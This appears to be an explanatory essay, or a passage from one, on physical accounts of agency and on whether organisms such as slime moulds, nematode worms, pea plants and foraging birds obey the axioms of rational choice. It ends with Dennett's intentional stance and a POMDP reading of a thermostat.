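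They point out a second gap in the argument themselves. If the agent knows in advance that the states around it belong to a particular set of perfectly distinguishable states, it can copy them exactly and meet all three conditions. In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, collapse never happens and people are quantum systems too, but they can deliberate because decoherence has supplied such a set. The argument therefore excludes only deliberation without a preferred set of states. A cell has such a set because it is large by quantum standards and in constant contact with its surroundings, so the no-cloning theorem isn't what would prevent a bacterium from deliberating.

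Another objection is that an agent doesn't need a model. A system that stored the best response to every input would do a single calculation each time and copy nothing. Adlam and colleagues reply that the list of responses would be impossibly long in a complex environment and of little use in new situations. Their argument is convincing for people, but less so for an organism that distinguishes only a few conditions.

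Finally, one could count a system as making decisions even if it doesn't deliberate. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran simple agents as reversible circuits on an IBM quantum computer, to serve as the observer in a test of quantum theory. One agent records a measurement and uses the record to decide how much to bet on a later measurement. But the experimenters worked out the betting policy beforehand by ordinary calculation. The circuit computes no probabilities or utilities while it runs, so expected utility explains its bets only through the people who designed it.

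### Rovelli on having alternatives

In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) asks a different question, how a system that obeys the laws of physics can have alternatives at all. He answers that when we call something an agent, we leave the physical causes of its behaviour out of our description. For someone studying the Moon's surface, a meteorite that hits it is an external agent, because its earlier history doesn't matter. A computer controlling a door is an internal agent, whose workings we could reconstruct. A person deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, whose workings are too complex to reconstruct.

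Suppose we describe the person and the door only by large-scale quantities. The description has one history up to the moment of choice and two possible histories afterwards, one with the door open and one with it shut. Deterministic laws allow this because many arrangements of particles fit the same large-scale history, and small differences between them can determine what the person does. If the laws are probabilistic, chance events can also determine the outcome. So the alternatives exist in the large-scale description, whether or not they exist in the complete one.

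The laws that govern particles work equally well in both directions of time, so it isn't obvious why histories should branch only towards the future. Rovelli attributes this to the growth of entropy and illustrates it with a simple model. A hot body, the agent, stands among N cold objects, the world. Now and then it touches one of them at random and passes it some heat, and that object stays warmer than the rest for a while. One of N possible outcomes has then occurred, which amounts to log₂ N bits of new information. Rovelli argues that this information can come only from the entropy produced by the flow of heat. No choice is therefore possible when everything is at the same temperature, and even a choice between two alternatives requires the agent's excess thermal energy to be well above the average thermal energy of a single degree of freedom in the world.

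The model shows that having alternatives takes very little physics, but the hot body has no preferences among the objects it might warm. When a system does have a basis for choosing, irreversibility no longer helps explain the choice. Rovelli says that a chess computer picks its move by rules, so the large-scale description already determines the move and the choice itself produces no entropy. The same would be true of an expected-utility maximizer whose beliefs and utilities were known. In Rovelli's account, then, irreversibility explains why an unpredictable agent can affect the future and not the past, but not what the agent is trying to achieve.

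Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define agency more strictly than Rovelli does in his widest sense of the word, which covers any system that affects another. They require an agent to process information, model its surroundings, and use the model in later interactions. Modelling may mean only sorting inputs into categories. A bacterium seems to qualify, since it sorts its surroundings by whether they are getting sweeter or less sweet and swims accordingly, while Rovelli's hot body doesn't. Their definition doesn't require an agent to maintain itself, or to compare alternatives, which Adlam and colleagues do require.

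With such a low threshold, some unlikely systems can count as agents. Barzegar and colleagues accept that even a single electron could in principle be an agent, if it sorted its interactions by its position and its spin. An atom may count if one treats it as a collection of particles, but not if one treats it as a single thing. Barzegar and colleagues want a notion of agency for interpreting quantum mechanics and the laws of nature, and these results may be tolerable for that purpose, but less so for a biologist who wants to know what distinguishes organisms from other systems.

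### What a bit costs

Any system that senses its surroundings over and over with a limited memory has to overwrite old records, and this takes energy. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, explain the cost with a memory made of one molecule in a box. The molecule stands for 0 if it is in one half and 1 if it is in the other. To reset the memory to 0 without knowing where the molecule is, one pushes it into the first half with a piston. Compressing the space from volume V to V′ at a constant temperature T takes work

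W = kT ln(V/V′),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume takes kT ln 2, which ends up as heat in the surroundings. This is Landauer's bound, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A cell pays for most of its work by splitting molecules of ATP. One molecule yields roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, depending on the concentrations in the cell, so it could in principle pay for erasing nearly 30 bits. Real molecular machinery costs more than the minimum. Even so, Landauer's bound by itself can hardly be what keeps bacteria from deliberating. (What the information is worth to the cell, for instance in keeping it alive, is a separate matter.)

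The minimum rises if a system has to respond before it knows what is coming next, as organisms do. In *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025) imagine Bob repeatedly asking Alice one of two questions at random, "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?" If he repeats a question straight away, she must repeat her answer. Otherwise she must answer at random. With an ordinary memory, she has to store two bits, the last question and the last answer. But the stored answer helps only if the same question comes up again, so on average her memory holds only half a bit of information about the next exchange. The other one and a half bits are wasted, so each answer dissipates at least 1.5 kT ln 2 as heat.

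If Alice stores the same four possibilities in overlapping states of a single qubit, the waste falls to 0.5 kT ln 2. This doesn't contradict Adlam and colleagues, because Alice follows a fixed strategy and doesn't compare actions, and Bob's questions arrive as ordinary information that she can copy. A quantum memory can therefore make an agent more efficient even if a purely quantum system can't deliberate.

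### Choosing when thinking is expensive

Expected utility theory ignores such costs. Ortega and Braun include them by supposing that a system starts with default probabilities p₀(x) of choosing each option x and pays to move away from them. It settles on the probabilities p(x) that maximize

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how much information it takes to get from the default to the final probabilities, and the resource parameter β says how cheap that information is. (They call the whole a free energy difference. The variational free energy in Karl Friston's theory of the brain is a different quantity.) The solution is

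p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take two options with utilities 1 and 0 and an even default. The chance of choosing the better one is then e^β/(e^β + 1):

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Information used, in bits | Expected utility minus information cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
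| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

When β is 1, always choosing the better option would take a full bit of information, which would subtract ln 2, or about 0.69, from the system's expected utility. The remaining 0.31 is less than the system would get by tossing a coin, so the best policy includes some mistakes. As β grows without limit, the mistakes disappear and the system maximizes expected utility.

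Ortega and Braun argue that a system can solve this harder problem without being cleverer than an ordinary maximizer, because it needn't reason about its limits. It can try options at random, keep the best so far, and stop when its resources run out. In one of their examples, each draw yields a number from 1 to 10 and carries a penalty of 0.02, and the best policy is to stop after about 35 draws. An observer would see only that the system usually ends up with a high number. Their formula is therefore another as-if description, although it describes choosers that make mistakes.

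Physics doesn't fix the value of β. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, Ortega (2010) points out that turning a train round can record one bit, as moving the molecule does, but takes far more work. For an organism, the main constraints may be time and the upkeep of its sense organs. An observer would have to estimate β from behaviour, but choices between the two options reveal only β multiplied by the difference in utility. If a worm picks the better food 73 per cent of the time, it may have a strong preference but discriminate poorly, or it may discriminate well and have only a weak preference.

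Whether this chooser obeys the axioms depends on what counts as a preference. If preferring A to B means picking A more often when offered only those two with an even default, its preferences are complete and transitive for any β above 0, because it picks the higher-utility option more often. They also satisfy Independence and Continuity if it values gambles at their expected utility. Ortega and Braun also allow a chooser to be optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. A constant degree of pessimism still fits the axioms, because it amounts to maximizing the expected value of a different utility function. To explain Allais's gambles, Ortega and Braun suggest that β may change with the context.

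The chooser also satisfies a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third option doesn't change how many times more often it picks A than B, as long as β and the relative default probabilities of A and B stay the same. Ortega and Braun note that a new option might change both. Their earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), assumes that differences in utility add up and that a system is more likely to choose what it values more, rather than starting from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It derives from these assumptions that differences in utility are proportional to differences in the logarithm of the choice probabilities. If a system never chose one of two options, the difference in utility between them would therefore have to be infinite.

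Single choices, by contrast, can violate Transitivity. Suppose three foods have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The chooser picks the best over the middle one 73 per cent of the time, the middle one over the worst 73 per cent of the time, and the best over the worst 88 per cent of the time. An experimenter who offered each of the three pairs once would find a cycle in about one test out of eight, even though the chooser's underlying preferences are transitive.

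## Food choices of slime moulds, worms and plants tested against the axioms

Three choices aren't enough to judge whether an organism violates transitivity, since random mistakes alone can produce a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that nobody should claim an individual violates transitivity without "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt", and that such evidence is lacking even for people. Slime moulds and worms are cheap, so biologists can observe hundreds or thousands of choices. But they usually get these numbers by testing many individuals once each, which makes it harder to say whose preferences they have measured.

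### A slime mould and a food it doesn't want

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It spends most of its life as a crawling mat that can cover more than 900 square centimetres. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that it consistently picks the better of two foods that differ in only one respect, such as calories. The mould could make most choices of this kind simply by moving towards the stronger stimulus, so a more demanding test has to make it trade one good against another.

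Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman ran such a test in 2011. Light damages the mould, so they offered oatmeal at three concentrations, each in the dark and in the light, which gave six options. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* explains that they took fragments from a starved group and a fed group, and that each fragment becomes a new individual. Given two options at a time, the fed moulds chose the richest food in the dark most often and the poorest food in the light least often. The starved moulds had similar preferences but were more willing to enter the light for rich food. Latty and Beekman found that the moulds ranked the options consistently, which satisfies transitivity.

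Adding a third option changed how the moulds chose between the first two, as Yong reports in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*. Given only 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in the light, the moulds chose each equally often. When Latty and Beekman added 1% oatmeal in the dark, the moulds had little interest in it, but about 80 per cent of them now chose the 3% food and about 20 per cent the 5% food.

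Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, conclude that the mould compares the foods available to it, as bees, birds and people do, rather than giving each food an absolute value. The result clearly violates the version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives that concerns how often a chooser picks each option. It is weaker evidence against utility maximization, because a maximizer that is indifferent between two foods can break the tie in any way. It could choose at random when there are two foods and favour the dark one when there are three. Ruling this out would require showing that a third option reverses a clear preference.

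The known mechanism makes an effect on ties plausible. Each part of the mould contracts rhythmically, faster when it touches food and slower in bright light, and affects the rhythm of its neighbours. Beekman and Latty explain that a vein carrying more fluid grows thicker at the expense of other veins. A small early advantage can therefore grow until the mould commits to one option. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* treats this kind of feedback as the key to collective decisions, but adds that house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants, which also decide collectively, are sometimes unaffected by a third option.

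The mould's trade-off between food and light also seems to vary. Beekman and Latty describe another experiment in which the mould would forage in the light only when the food there was five times as concentrated as in the dark. In the third-option experiment, 5% oatmeal in the light was as attractive as 3% in the dark. Hunger may explain the difference, since Scientific American describes the third-option effect in starved moulds.

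More recent work on the mould is mostly about how it chooses. The mould does not consistently find optimal solutions, such as the shortest path through a maze, although *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025) also credits it with doing so. Beekman and Latty describe a maze with 32,678 possible paths, of which two were the shortest, and the mould's first network often used neither. Even an organism that always found the shortest path to food could have inconsistent preferences between foods.

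### How to catch an inconsistent shopper

Tests that offer a choice between two fixed items do not vary the quantities. Economists have a stronger test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which uses choices between different amounts of two or more goods.

Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday oranges cost $2 and apples $1, and she buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday oranges cost $1 and apples $2, and she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples. On Monday she could have had 2 oranges and 4 apples for her $8, which is Tuesday's purchase plus an apple. If more fruit is always better, she must prefer Monday's purchase to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have had 4 oranges and 2 apples, which is Monday's purchase plus an orange, so she must also prefer Tuesday's purchase to Monday's. No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit can explain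 both choices.

In general, let xᵢ be the bundle of goods that she buys on occasion i, and pᵢ·x the cost of a bundle x at that day's prices. Her choice reveals that she likes xᵢ at least as much as xⱼ if

pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ,

because she could have afforded xⱼ. If xⱼ would have cost less, the choice reveals a strict preference. GARP says that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another, no choice may reveal a strict preference in the opposite direction. A record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits it.

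An organism that satisfies GARP behaves as if it maximizes utility. But the test involves no gambles, so the result doesn't show that the organism maximizes *expected* utility, and it gives no evidence about Independence or Continuity.

### Seven budgets for a worm

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied GARP to the worm, which has about 300 neurons. They clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of bacteria, one more nourishing than the other, with its head free to swing between them. Electrodes recorded how often its throat pumped in each stream during 12 minutes. The pumps were the worm's budget, since a pump used in one stream could not be used in the other. A food's price was the number of pumps needed to swallow each bacterium, so halving the food's density doubled its price.

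The experiment used seven combinations of food densities, called budgets. Of the 203 worms, 104 had been feeding on both foods since the day before and 99 had not. Between 6 and 28 worms from each group fed on each budget. Neither group's average choices violated GARP.

Passing on these seven budgets is weak evidence that worms satisfy the axioms, because Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass 87 per cent of the time. They therefore considered a standard set of 11 budgets, on which random choices would pass only 6 per cent of the time. They didn't test worms on these budgets, but fitted a curve to the original data to predict the worms' choices, and estimated that the worms would pass at least 98 per cent of the time.

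They also proved that any curve of this shape must satisfy GARP. On the curve, the average worm spends a larger share of its pumps on the better food as that food becomes relatively denser. To violate GARP, the worms would have to eat more of the better food on a budget where it is relatively sparse than on a crossing budget where it is relatively dense. That can't happen if the share never falls as the food gets denser, since each pump then also brings in more of it. So the prediction for the 11 budgets adds no independent evidence.

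The same proof applies to a worm that cannot smell and whose head spends half its time in each stream, whatever the streams contain. Because this share never changes, its choices satisfy GARP on any set of budgets. An economist could describe the worm as maximizing the amount of one food multiplied by the amount of the other.

The figure of 87 per cent assumes a single random choice on each budget, but the data points are averages over many worms. If every worm chose at random, the averages would lie close to one half on every budget and so pass the test even more easily.

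Each worm also fed on only one budget, so it had no opportunity to contradict itself. The experiment therefore gives the preferences of an average worm and can't show that any single worm is consistent. This is less of a problem than it would be with people, because laboratory worms of the same strain are nearly identical genetically and grow up in the same conditions.

Other results in the study are better evidence of preference, because the blind worm would produce none of them. When both foods were equally dense, the worms pumped more on the more nourishing one, and more still if they already knew both foods. They switched to the other food when the better one was dilute enough. In a separate test with one food at a time, halving its density cut consumption to about a quarter.

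Katzen and colleagues don't know what the worms are maximizing. A worm that maximized the amount of good food, the total amount of food or its expected growth would feed from only one stream, but the worms usually fed from both. They may benefit from variety, or from checking whether something better has appeared on the other side. They may also be unable to reverse a swing of the head quickly enough, in which case the fitted utility function partly describes how the worm's body moves.

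For comparison, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies' choices ranked females from different inbred lines consistently. According to Katzen and colleagues, there were ten lines, which make 45 pairs. If a coin toss decided the majority choice for each pair, the chance of a consistent ranking would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. This test is much harder to pass by accident, although it doesn't involve quantities.

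### Three smells in a circle

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues found that the same species does violate transitivity. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different attractive smell or salt on each side, and a drug at each source that paralysed the worms on arrival. The 28 options were various doses of seven chemicals, plus a plain buffer solution. They tested all 378 pairs, using 5,670 dishes. In more than 85 per cent of cases, the worms preferred the option that had attracted them more strongly when tested against plain buffer.

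The 28 options make 3,276 possible sets of three. The data were good enough to classify 351 of them, 243 of which involved three different chemicals. Only 3 per cent of the 243, or about seven, formed a complete cycle. Iwanir and colleagues warn that such percentages depend heavily on which chemicals one tests. They then looked for the doses that gave the clearest cycle and repeated the test on 14 days. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

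Majority preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose that a third of the worms rank three smells A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. These worms now significantly preferred diacetyl, so their first choice was probably due to chance rather than unusual taste.

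Retesting this one pair is enough. Suppose every worm ranks diacetyl above trimethylthiazole. Most worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, so if their preferences were transitive, most should also have preferred diacetyl to isoamyl alcohol. Instead, most preferred isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl.

The cycle arises because one smell changes the worm's response to another. When Iwanir and colleagues filled the dish with a moderate background of diacetyl, trimethylthiazole repelled the worms instead of attracting them. Diacetyl still attracted the worms against a background of trimethylthiazole. Mutants without the worm's receptor for diacetyl still approached trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present.

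Iwanir and colleagues used this knowledge to design a test with three options. When the third option was plain buffer, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When it was trimethylthiazole, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10 per cent chose trimethylthiazole itself. Changing the third option reversed a clear preference, so the worms can't just be settling a tie differently, as the slime moulds might be. The result also violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make a chooser more likely to pick one of the others.

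Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, put 200 to 400 worms on each plate and tested how a third smell affected their choice between two others. In most combinations it made no difference. The preference changed when a neuron that detects the favourite smell, but not the other option, also detected the third smell. For example, adding butanone made the worms less likely to choose benzaldehyde over pyrazine.

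Cohen and colleagues tested whether worms benefit from avoiding butanone and benzaldehyde together because the combination signals something harmful in nature. When they mixed the two smells in one spot, the worms liked the mixture better than benzaldehyde alone. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is a "bug" due to limits of the nervous system. The result counts against a harmful combination, but the inconsistency could still have some other benefit. For example, the smell of butanone could carry information about what other food is nearby.

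### Pea plants and variable soil

None of these experiments offered gambles. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) came closer by giving slime moulds a version of the two-armed bandit problem, in which a chooser must learn from repeated samples which of two sources yields more. The moulds took account of both how often they found food and how much they found.

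In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh tested plants' response to risk more directly. They divided each plant's roots between two pots that supplied the same amount of nutrients on average, with a constant supply in one and a variable supply in the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high.

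A plant could do this while maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. It would have to rise more and more steeply at low nutrient levels, so that a good period adds more utility than a bad period removes, and level off at high ones. But Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh point out that the way roots respond to nitrogen could produce the pattern even if that response didn't evolve to deal with risk. The plants' behaviour is consistent with expected utility theory, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether they obey Independence. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms* lists the pea plant among organisms with "decision-like behaviours", which is an appropriately cautious description.

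### The overnight forager

An example shows why an animal with a fixed aim may reverse its choices. A small bird needs 5 units of stored energy to survive the night. Just before dark, it can take 1 unit of food for certain or gamble on an even chance of 0 or 2 units. Both options yield 1 unit on average.

| Energy in reserve | Chance of survival with the sure unit | Chance of survival with the gamble |
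|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The bird needs 5 units in reserve at nightfall to survive, so only the gamble can save it if it has 3, while the sure unit always saves it if it has 4. Its choices obey all the axioms if the outcomes are its reserves at nightfall, with a utility of 1 for 5 units or more and 0 for anything less. An observer who knew only what food was on offer might call the bird inconsistent, because it would prefer the gamble on one evening and the sure unit on the next.

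The same bird can appear to violate transitivity. Suppose a worse gamble offers a 40 per cent chance of 2 units and otherwise nothing. The bird prefers the even gamble to the worse one whether it has 3 or 4 units in reserve. It chooses the worse gamble over the sure unit when it has 3, and the sure unit over the even gamble when it has 4. These three preferences form a cycle, which would never appear if the bird had the same reserves in every test.

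This problem affects real experiments. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that experimenters can tell people what the options are, but animals have to learn by experience. Animals that learn about different sets of options may eat different amounts during training, and so start the test in different states. In the paper's experiments with starlings, adding an inferior option changed the birds' choices when their states differed between the sets, but not when the experimenters removed that difference.

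The sharp threshold in the example is a simplification. In *State-dependent mortality can enhance behavioral unpredictability*, Okuyama (2020) models a forager whose reserves affect its risk of death at every step and its reproduction at the end, and finds that the effect of reserves on mortality can favour more variable foraging.

### Options worth having but not taking

An animal's choices can depend on its expectations as well as its reserves. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that obtains food at the highest possible rate can violate transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. One reason is that the options it sees now may indicate what will be available soon.

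Suppose one food provides 10 units of energy and takes 10 minutes to eat, while another provides 4 units and takes 2 minutes. If an animal could otherwise expect to gain half a unit per minute, it forgoes 5 units by eating the large food and 1 unit by eating the small one. The net gains are 5 and 3, so it should take the large food. If it could otherwise expect 1 unit per minute, the net gains are 0 and 2, so it should take the small one. Now suppose a tiny seed, not worth eating, is found only where food is plentiful. Adding the seed to the choice would lead the animal to expect more food elsewhere and switch from the large food to the small one, even though it never eats the seed.

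Optimal behaviour can also violate regularity, as Pete Trimmer showed in 2013 with models in which behaviour depends on the animal's state. The overnight forager is an example if it starts with 2 units and can feed twice. If it takes the sure unit first, it has 3 units, and the gamble then gives it a 0.5 chance of survival. If it gambles first, it has either 4 units, so the sure unit will save it, or 2, so it will die. Its chance of survival is again 0.5, so the bird is indifferent between the two orders.

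If a long shot, a 10 per cent chance of 3 units, is also available on both occasions, a bird that has gambled and lost still has a 0.1 chance of survival. Gambling first now leads to survival with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Taking the sure unit first still gives 0.5, because the ordinary gamble is then a better second choice than the long shot. Starting with the long shot gives only 0.19. A bird that used to choose at random between the sure unit and the gamble will now always gamble first, so adding the long shot has raised the probability of the gamble from 50 to 100 per cent, even though the bird never takes the long shot first.

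This resembles what happened to the slime moulds, but that doesn't show that the moulds were behaving optimally. To establish that, a biologist would have to show that the 1% oatmeal is a more useful fallback for a mould heading for the 3% food than for one heading for the 5% food. The explanation also predicts that the bird would go back to being indifferent if the long shot were available only on the first occasion.

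Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues find in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that a process that produces intransitive choices can make decisions more accurate when there is noise in the brain. In this case the inconsistency is real, but preventing it would do the chooser more harm than good.

*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) examines monkeys that don't prefer a favourite food plus a less-liked food to the favourite alone, which violates the assumption in GARP that more is better. The paper notes that natural selection does not operate by principles of coherence, which is a good reason to expect violations. It also suggests that apparently irrational choices can be adaptive, but showing that this violation is adaptive would require measuring what the monkeys gain from it.

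### What could still refute the axioms?

*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post on the work of McNamara and colleagues, argues that such results shouldn't surprise careful thinkers, because an organism that prefers one food when more of another is likely to appear later need not prefer it in all circumstances. This is correct, but an observer who is free to add such details can make any choices look consistent, as with regret and hunger.

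Iwanir and colleagues' data cover 378 pairwise comparisons among 28 options. If each option has one utility, 28 numbers have to account for all the comparisons, so the theory can easily fail. It mostly succeeds, since the options' attractiveness against buffer predicts more than 85 per cent of the preferences. If an option's utility may depend on what it is paired with, there are 756 utilities, two for each comparison. These can be chosen to fit any result, so they can't be used to predict the preference in an untested pair.

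The defence is therefore useful only if a test could refute it. The starling experiments were such a test, because the effect could have persisted when the experimenters made the birds' states equal. The overnight forager can be tested too. With 3 units in reserve, it chooses between 1 unit for certain, which leaves it with 4, and an even chance of 0 or 2, which leaves it with 3 or 5. With 2 units in reserve, it would face the same final outcomes if the experimenter offered it 2 units for certain or an even chance of 1 or 3. If only its reserves at nightfall matter, it must make the same choice both times. A bird that reliably gambled in the first case but not in the second would refute the claim that it obeys the axioms with respect to its final reserves.

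A bird that took the sure unit of food when its reserves were at 3 and the gamble when they were at 4 wouldn't be maximizing its chance of surviving the night, but another utility function over final reserves could fit both choices. An experiment can therefore show that a biologist has assumed the wrong goal without showing that the animal violates the axioms.

The worms' cycle is difficult to explain by bodily state, because Iwanir and colleagues raised all the worms in the same way and deprived them of food for 45 to 60 minutes before the tests. One could instead treat "trimethylthiazole with diacetyl nearby" as a different option from trimethylthiazole alone. The background experiments provide independent evidence for this, since they showed that diacetyl changes the worm's response. But this makes the choices consistent only by giving up the idea that the worm has a fixed value for each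 smell, which the experiment set out to test.

The experiments on slime moulds, worms and pea plants do not test Independence, but the forager example shows how one could. Suppose a bird with 3 units prefers the gamble to the sure unit. The experimenter arranges that, half the time, whichever option the bird chooses yields nothing. Independence implies that the bird should still choose the gamble. If it switched to the sure unit, the change couldn't be due to its reserves, which would be the same in both tests.

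## Why almost any physical system can be described as pursuing a goal

Experiments on worms and birds can count against the axioms only because the experimenters decide beforehand what the options are and what the animal stands to gain. An observer who starts from behaviour alone can choose which goal and beliefs to attribute to the system, and can therefore describe even a rock as perfectly rational. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), which holds that whether something is an agent depends on the chosen frame of reference, gives the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock.

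### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett dealt with such cases by asking whether assuming a goal helps to predict the system. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and knowledge of the system's make-up. From the design stance, one assumes the system will do what it is for, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts it will act accordingly.

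For Dennett, a system is an agent if, in practice, the intentional stance predicts its behavior better than physics or knowledge of its design would. In principle, someone who knew the position of every atom and had unlimited time could predict a chess player's moves from physics alone. Nobody can do this, but anyone who knows chess can guess that the player will move a threatened queen.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is on the "knife edge" between a mechanical description and one in terms of goals, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they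 use the part of the program AlphaGo that picks a move without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win at go takes only a few words. So a system that merely reacts to its input can still be a good candidate for the intentional stance.

### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Dennett's test informally compares descriptions by how useful they are. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask a narrower question that has a mathematical answer. They assume the observer already knows how the system works inside, and ask whether one can read beliefs and a goal into its internal states without contradiction. Their definition has five parts.

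1. *The machine.* The system has a set of internal states. At each step it receives an input and moves to a new internal state, perhaps partly at random. Its output depends only on the state it is in.
2. *The problem.* The observer imagines a world with a hidden state, which changes from step to step, partly in response to the machine's outputs, and which produces the machine's inputs. Each combination of hidden state and output earns a reward. Mathematicians call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.
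3. *The beliefs.* The observer assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. This is what the machine "believes" when it is in that internal state.
4. *Consistency.* The beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule. Suppose the machine is in a state that stands for belief b, gives output a and receives input s. Its next internal state must then stand for the belief b′ with

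   b′(h′) ∝ Σ κ(h′, s | h, a) × b(h),

   where the sum runs over the hidden states h, and κ(h′, s | h, a) is the probability in the imagined world that h and a lead to hidden state h′ and input s. The sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. *Optimality.* In every internal state, the output must be one that maximizes expected total reward given the belief. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step.

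If a POMDP and a set of beliefs meet these conditions, Biehl and Virgo call the system and the POMDP together an agent. The system alone is not an agent, and it never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

Take a thermostat with two internal states. Every minute its sensor reports "cold" or "warm". After "cold" the thermostat goes into state A, which turns the heater on, and after "warm" it goes into state B, which turns the heater off.

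In one sensible interpretation, the room is either cold or warm. With the heater on, the room will be warm in the next minute with probability 0.9. With the heater off, a warm room stays warm with probability 0.8, and a cold room becomes warm with probability 0.1. Each warm minute adds 1 to the reward, each minute of heating subtracts 0.2, and γ is 0.5. The sensor is always right, so by Bayes' rule each report makes the thermostat certain whether the room is cold or warm, whatever it believed before. State A can therefore stand for certainty that the room is cold, and state B for certainty that it is warm.

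The outputs also have to be optimal. Let D be how much better off the thermostat is in a warm room than in a cold one. A warm room earns 1 and saves 0.2 on heating, and the chance that the next minute will be warm is 0.8 instead of 0.9, so

D = 1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) × D,

which makes D about 1.14. Heating a cold room raises the chance of a warm minute from 0.1 to 0.9. That is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.14, or about 0.46, which is more than the heating costs. Heating a warm room raises the chance only from 0.8 to 0.9, which is worth about 0.06. The thermostat is right to heat the room when it is cold and to stop when it is warm.

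The same thermostat also fits a much stranger interpretation, in which a new coin toss each minute decides whether the room is cold or warm, the heater has no effect on the temperature, and the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, and 0 otherwise. After the sensor reports "cold", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the room is cold. State A can stand for this belief, and heating then earns 0.9 on average, against 0.1 for not heating. This interpretation is consistent even though it falsely assumes that the heater doesn't warm the room.

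Biehl and Virgo deliberately allow almost any physical system to be described as pursuing a goal. They say beliefs must be consistent but needn't be correct, so whether an interpretation exists depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings. They even allow an interpretation in which a machine with no outputs influences the hidden state. By contrast, work on the free energy principle originally derived a system's model of the world from its actual environment.

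The definition does exclude some interpretations. Suppose an observer says that the thermostat believes the room's temperature never changes and treats its sensor as 90 per cent reliable. If one report of "cold" makes it 90 per cent confident that the room is cold, a second should make it about 99 per cent confident. But the thermostat has only two internal states, and it is in state A after both reports. State A can't stand for both beliefs, so the thermostat can't accumulate evidence as this interpretation requires.

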